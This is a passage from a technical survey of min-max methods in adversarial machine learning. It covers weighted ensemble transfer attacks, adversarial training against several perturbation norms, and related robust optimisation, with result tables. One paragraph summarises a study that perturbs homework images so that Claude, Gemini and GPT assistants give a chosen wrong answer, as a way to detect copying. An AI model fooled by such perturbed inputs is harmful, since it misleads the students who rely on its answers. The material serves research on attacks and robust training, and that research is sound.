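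Yang and colleagues keep the weights equal and vary the surrogate models. Their attack draws four models at random from a pool of 20 at each of its 10 iterations. If the draws are independent, it uses about 18 of the 20 models in total, but each iteration takes no more computation than in an attack on four fixed models. The next table gives the average success on eight unseen models and defences, with two standard techniques for improving transfer. One of these, the translation technique, smooths the gradient so that the perturbation works on slightly shifted copies of the image.

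| Attack | With momentum | With translation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, four fixed surrogates | 72.6% | 79.0% |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| CWA | 73.2% | 65.1% |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| SMER | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| Equal weights, four random surrogates per iteration | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| Equal weights, all 20 surrogates | 93.2% | 94.5% |

SVRE and SMER beat equal weights on four fixed surrogates here, unlike in the benchmark, but they take far more computation. With momentum, SVRE took 37 minutes for 1,000 images and SMER took 93, while the random selection took 6. An equal-weight attack on all 20 surrogates would take about 30 minutes and succeeds far more often, although it needs much more memory. An attacker with many models available gains more from using them all than from carefully weighting four of them.

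This fits the guarantee for unseen models. Each added surrogate can only raise the largest loss on the list, so an unseen model's loss is more likely to fall below it. But the attacker then has to fool more models before the guarantee is useful. A min-max attack on 20 surrogates might use most of its budget on one unusually resistant model, and Yang and colleagues didn't test whether that would help or hurt transfer.

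Equal weights remain in use. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) perturb the pictures in multiple-choice homework so that an AI assistant gives a particular wrong answer. A student who copies many of these answers leaves a recognisable pattern. The assistants come from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, and Braun and colleagues have no access to their parameters. They therefore minimise the negative log-probability of the chosen wrong answer, averaged with equal weights over $M$ surrogates.

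They test each perturbation by querying the assistants repeatedly, rather than relying on the surrogates to predict success, and keep only the questions on which the attack works often enough. Under their assumptions about how students answer, 20 such questions are enough to detect at least 95% of students who copy throughout, while wrongly flagging fewer than 8 in 10,000 others. Because they can discard failures, they need only a modest success rate from the attack. An attacker with a single image and no queries can't discard failures, and would benefit more from a better weighting rule if one could be shown to transfer.

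## The defender's version: robust training with learned weights

Adversarial training is also a min-max problem, and Wang and colleagues extend it by learning weights over types of attack.

| | Min-max attack | Adversarial training | Training against several attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise over | the perturbation | the network's parameters | the network's parameters |
| Maximise over | weights on the target models | the perturbation | weights on the attack types, and one perturbation per type |
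| Stays fixed | the target models | the training data and the size limit | the training data, the attack types and their size limits |
| Result | a perturbed input | a network | a network |

A min-max solution protects the player who minimises. In the attack, that player is the attacker, so running the attack for longer doesn't make any network more robust. In adversarial training, the defender minimises and the opposing player chooses the perturbation. A defender could train a network on images from a min-max attack, but the protection would come from the training.

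Let $J_\theta(x+\delta)$ be the error of a network with parameters $\theta$ on a perturbed image, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over the training data. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{X}}J_\theta(x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

Each training step runs PGD to find a perturbation with a high error, then holds it fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower that error. Danskin's theorem justifies holding it fixed, because the gradient of the worst-case error equals the gradient of the error at the worst perturbation. For example, suppose the error is $(\theta-\delta)^2$ and $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1. At $\theta=0.5$ the worst perturbation is −1, and the gradient with $\delta$ fixed there is 3. The worst-case error is $(|\theta|+1)^2$, and its gradient at 0.5 is also 3. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union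 of Multiple Perturbation Models* that PGD doesn't find the exact maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but that the training works well in practice.

### Several attack types at once

Adversarial training protects mainly against the type of perturbation used in training. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ perturbations, and it classified 50.7% of images correctly under L∞ attacks but only 16.0% under L1 attacks.

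Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In a version of their example, the label is −1 or 1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and 10,000 weak features each equal 0.02 times the label plus noise with standard deviation 1. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, an L∞ change of 0.04 does not affect its answer, but an L1 change of 2 can move that feature from 1 to −1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right about 98% of the time, since for label 1 their sum has mean 200 and standard deviation 100. The same L1 change moves the sum by only 2, but an L∞ change of 0.04 on every feature moves it by 400. By their theorem, no classifier can have an average error below ½ across these two attack types, so none beats one that always gives the same answer.

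The conflict was milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 network against both L∞ and L1 attacks, with smaller limits on the attacks than Maini and colleagues used. The network kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either type for each image. Separate networks, each trained and tested on only one type, kept 71.0% against L∞ and 66.2% against L1.

Tramèr and Boneh propose two ways to train on several types of attack. Both run a separate attack of each type on every training image. The AVG method then trains on all the resulting images equally, which corresponds to an attack with equal weights. The MAX method trains only on the image with the highest loss, which corresponds to an attack that puts all the weight on the largest loss.

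Maini and colleagues add a third method, multi steepest descent (MSD), which combines the perturbation types within a single attack. MSD tries one step of each type from the current perturbation. The L∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the pixels with the largest gradients. MSD returns each candidate to the allowed set for its own norm, keeps the one with the highest error, and repeats. It can therefore follow an L∞ step with an L1 step, which separate attacks can't do.

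MAX and AVG were unreliable. With three norms, MAX did better than AVG on MNIST (42.1% accuracy against 34.9%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (34.9% against 40.6%). When Maini and colleagues searched for good MNIST settings, MAX exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the configurations they tried, whereas MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of runs.

In theory, MAX is the right method for a defender who faces the worst of several attacks. It can fail because PGD doesn't always find the worst perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh trace part of the problem on MNIST to gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't point toward the changes that would fool it. Their networks learned filters that output zero for small pixel values, such as $\max(0,v-0.3)$ for a pixel value $v$. Most MNIST pixels are zero, so an L∞ change of up to 0.3 has no effect on such a filter. An L1 attack could raise one pixel to 1 and change the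 filter's output to 0.7, but the slope at zero is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. For this reason, a network trained on all three norms looked robust to L1 and L2 attacks, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients.

### Learned weights over attack types

Wang and colleagues start from the same worst case as MAX. There are now $K$ attack types instead of $K$ models, and type $i$ has its own perturbation $\delta_i$ and allowed set $\mathcal{X}_i$. The defender wants to minimise

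$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_i\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{X}_i}J_\theta(x+\delta_i)\Bigr]$$

They prove a lemma that replaces the two maximisations with a single one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{w\in\mathcal{P},\;\delta_i\in\mathcal{X}_i}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iJ_\theta(x+\delta_i)\Bigr]$$

As in the attack, the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the largest error. Each perturbation appears in only one term, and that term's weight can't be negative, so maximizing each error separately also maximizes the weighted sum. If the largest errors for three attack types are 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7, both formulas give 1.1, and the second formula puts all the weight on the attack type with error 1.1. Wang and colleagues then subtract the same penalty as in APGDA. With $\gamma=0$ the problem is the one that MAX is meant to solve, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches AVG.

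These weights average the errors from separate perturbations. With equal weights on noise and rotation, the network trains on a noisy image and a separate rotated one, which doesn't prepare it for an image with a little of both. Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixtures by splitting the attacker's budget between L∞ noise and a small rotation or shift. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type and 56.0% when it could mix them. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise made less difference, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

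The algorithm that Wang and colleagues use for the penalised problem is alternating multi-step projected gradient descent (AMPGD). Each iteration has two parts:

1. With the weights and perturbations fixed, take a stochastic gradient descent step that lowers the weighted error by changing $\theta$.
2. With $\theta$ fixed, take $R$ projected ascent steps on the weights and on all $K$ perturbations.

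APGDA can take single ascent steps because, for any fixed perturbation, its penalised objective is strongly concave in the weights and so has a single peak. AMPGD's objective lacks this property because its maximising player also controls the perturbations. A network's error isn't generally concave in the perturbation, and multiplying each error by a variable weight can also break concavity.

To see this, suppose two attack types have errors $\delta_1$ and $2\delta_2$, with both perturbations between 0 and 1. The objective without a penalty is

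$$w_1\delta_1+2w_2\delta_2$$

The objective's highest value is 2, with all the weight on type 2 and $\delta_2=1$. But suppose the ascent reaches a point where all the weight is on type 1, $\delta_1=1$ and $\delta_2=0$. Type 2 has no error there, so the ascent doesn't shift any weight to it. Because type 2 has no weight, the gradient for $\delta_2$ is also zero. The ascent stays at a value of 1, even though each error is linear in its own $\delta$.

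In this example, any $\gamma$ above 1 keeps some weight on type 2, so the ascent doesn't get stuck. An implementation could also leave $w_i$ out of the perturbation steps, since each perturbation should maximise its own error whatever its weight. Neither change addresses the non-concavity of the network itself. Wang and colleagues say that convergence for such problems is still an open question in general, and cite one guarantee that requires a strict version of the PL condition.

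Gradient masking can also distort the weights, because they depend on the errors that the attack finds rather than the largest errors that exist. If masking hides a weakness to L1 perturbations, those perturbations get too little weight in training.

The training time of MAX and AVG grows in proportion to the number of attack types, and AMPGD takes 1.15 times as long as they do.

### How AMPGD compared in 2021

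Wang and colleagues used the same architectures and size limits as Maini and colleagues, and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better for the defender. An image counts as correct in the "all three" rows only if the network classifies it correctly under attack in every norm.

| Dataset, norm and limit | MAX | AVG | MSD | AMPGD |
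|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: L∞, 0.03 | 39.2% | 40.7% | 44.4% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10: L2, 0.5 | 62.0% | 65.5% | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10: L1, 12 | 36.0% | 58.8% | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10: all three | 30.8% | 40.4% | 44.1% | 46.2% |
| MNIST: L∞, 0.3 | 55.0% | 52.8% | 56.6% | 74.4% |
| MNIST: L2, 2.0 | 56.9% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 63.8% |
| MNIST: L1, 10 | 46.5% | 40.7% | 70.0% | 60.5% |
| MNIST: all three | 36.9% | 30.5% | 55.9% | 59.3% |

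AMPGD had the highest accuracy against all three norms together on both datasets, but not against each norm separately. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly behind MSD and AVG under L2 attacks and 6.5 points behind AVG under L1 attacks. On MNIST, MSD was ahead by 4.3 points under L2 and 9.5 points under L1, but AMPGD made up for this with a lead of almost 18 points under L∞, where MSD was weakest. The attacks with learned weights showed a similar trade-off.

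On CIFAR-10, AVG has the highest mean accuracy over the three norms, at 55.0%, compared with 54.5% for AMPGD and 53.9% for MSD. AVG optimises something close to this mean. It suits a defender who expects each attack type equally often, while AMPGD suits one facing an attacker who can pick the most damaging type for each image.

On CIFAR-10, training against three norms with AMPGD lowered accuracy under L∞ attacks by less than a point compared with training only against L∞ perturbations. The L∞-only network had 47.8% accuracy under L∞ attacks but just 13.7% under L1 attacks. The gap under L∞ attacks was larger on MNIST, where the L∞-only network had 89.5% accuracy and AMPGD had 74.4%.

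The results also depend on which attacks are used for testing. Under the older attacks that Maini and colleagues used, AMPGD led MSD under L1 on MNIST, by 67.2% to 65.0%, but it was well behind under AutoAttack. AutoAttack isn't always the stronger test, since AMPGD scored 52.3% against it under L1 on CIFAR-10 and only 50.0% against the older attacks. Under the older attacks, AMPGD still led against all three norms, by 48.7% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% to 58.4% on MNIST.

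AMPGD's CIFAR-10 lead over MSD is small. Maini and colleagues tested 1,000 images, and if the AutoAttack test used the same number, the 2.1-point lead is only 21 images. The tables don't show how much results vary across repeated training runs. They also don't include AMPGD with equal weights, so the learned weights may not account for the whole difference. In a separate MNIST experiment, the weight on the L2 attack did grow, as intended, when Wang and colleagues raised the L2 limit from 1.0 to 4.0 and kept the L∞ limit at 0.2.

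These results date from 2021 and compare AMPGD only with methods from 2019 and 2020, so they don't measure how well defences in 2025 or 2026 handle several norms.

### A trained classifier as the opponent

An attacker can also train the opposing player. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, train a generator $g$, a network that turns images into adversarial ones, against a classifier $f$ that learns to resist it:

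$$\max_g\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $z$ is random noise, and $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of classifiers that the attacker believes contains the target, such as all networks with one architecture. The generator's output must stay within the usual size limit. The opponent can choose any classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, whereas in the earlier attacks it could only shift weight among $K$ fixed models. After training, the attacker uses the generator on a target they have never queried.

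If the generator is optimal and the game has value $V$, every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ has an average loss of at least $V$ on the generated images. This bound requires only that the target belong to $\mathcal{F}$, unlike the bound for unseen models in the previous section. But $V$ could be small, and because it is an average, it doesn't guarantee success on any particular image.

The noise lets the generator draw different perturbations for the same image, as the randomised attacks do. Against linear classifiers with two classes, this variation is unnecessary because the best L∞ attack moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the correct class's score. If the feature weights are (2, −1) and $\epsilon=0.1$, the attack moves a positive example by (−0.1, 0.1) and lowers the score by 0.3.

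The same game can also produce a defence. Bose and colleagues prove that swapping the minimum and maximum leaves the value unchanged if the loss and the distance measure are convex, the generator can be any measurable function within the size limit, and $\mathcal{F}$ is convex. The classifier at equilibrium then solves the robust training problem against the generator. Convexity of $\mathcal{F}$ means that averaging two classifiers in $\mathcal{F}$ gives another classifier in $\mathcal{F}$. Linear classifiers on fixed features satisfy this condition, but networks with a fixed architecture generally don't.

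Bose and colleagues trained the classifier to get a stronger attack and left robust training for future work. They also trained it to classify ordinary images correctly, as a real target does, which keeps the generator from being trained against classifiers that the attacker is unlikely to meet. They found this second task essential for the strongest attacks.

On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.03125, they attacked networks with architectures different from the one they had trained on. With a VGG-16 source, the unseen Inception-v3 networks misclassified 89.5% of the generated images, compared with 60.9% for the best rival attack. With a ResNet-18 source, the gap was much smaller, 88.4% to 85.8%. The attack was far less effective against an adversarially trained network, which misclassified 21.6% of the generated images and 12.9% of the unperturbed ones. All the rival attacks in the cross-architecture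 test used a single source classifier, so the test doesn't show whether a trained opponent works better than a weighted list of models.

According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know about their targets, this work connects min-max optimisation with an older account of adversarial examples as a security game.

### Where the learned weights came from

The idea of learning weights in Wang and colleagues' attack came from research on training. In an early example, Namkoong and Duchi (2016) trained a model under the worst weighting of the examples in one dataset, with theory that covers convex losses. Qian, Zhu and colleagues describe this work in *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* (2018).

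Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, allow non-convex losses, including those of neural networks. They assume a training method that comes within a factor $\alpha$ of the lowest loss for any fixed weights. Each round trains a network with the current weights, then raises the weights of the losses on which it did badly. After $T$ rounds with $m$ losses between 0 and 1, a random draw from the stored networks has an expected loss on every objective of at most

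$$\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest worst-case loss that any single network can achieve. With four objectives and 100 rounds, the second term is 0.17. Perdomo and Singer's attack has the same structure, with stored perturbations in place of stored networks.

If the loss is convex in the network's prediction, as cross-entropy is, the defender can average the stored networks' predictions to get one classifier with the same guarantee. An attacker can't average perturbations in this way. In the earlier example with two opposed models, the perturbations −1 and 1 average to 0, which fools neither model. Chen and colleagues also prove that finding a single robust solution is NP-hard in general, even with an exact method for fixed weights.

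Qian and colleagues train one model for several domains, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. They choose the model's parameters to minimise the weighted loss and the domain weights to maximise it. To keep all the weight from going to one difficult domain, they subtract the squared distance between the weights and a chosen prior. When the prior weights all domains equally, the penalty and the projected weight step are the same as in APGDA. Wang and colleagues replaced the model's parameters with a perturbation and the domains with target models. The penalty also improves Qian and colleagues' convergence bound for the model from order $1/T^{1/3}$ to $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.

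Their prior doesn't have to weight every domain equally. A company could favour the domains that matter most to its business. An attacker could favour the models it is most likely to meet, though Wang and colleagues use only an equal prior.

When Wang and colleagues returned to training with AMPGD, they also changed where the weights apply. Qian and colleagues use one set of weights for the whole training set. The AMPGD objective takes the maximum inside the average over images, so each image can have its own weights. Suppose one attack type causes errors of 1 and 0 on two images, and another causes errors of 0 and 1. Both types have an average error of ½, so shared weights cannot raise the average above ½. Separate weights for each image give 1, which is the right measure if the attacker can choose a different attack for every image.

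*RoME* (2025) uses learned domain weights to train a model that predicts solutions to mixed-integer linear programs, optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The domains are problem families, and each family's weight is proportional to $e^{\eta L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the family's loss and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights respond to the losses. With $\eta=1$ and losses of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. A weight can become very small but never zero, so every family continues to influence the training.
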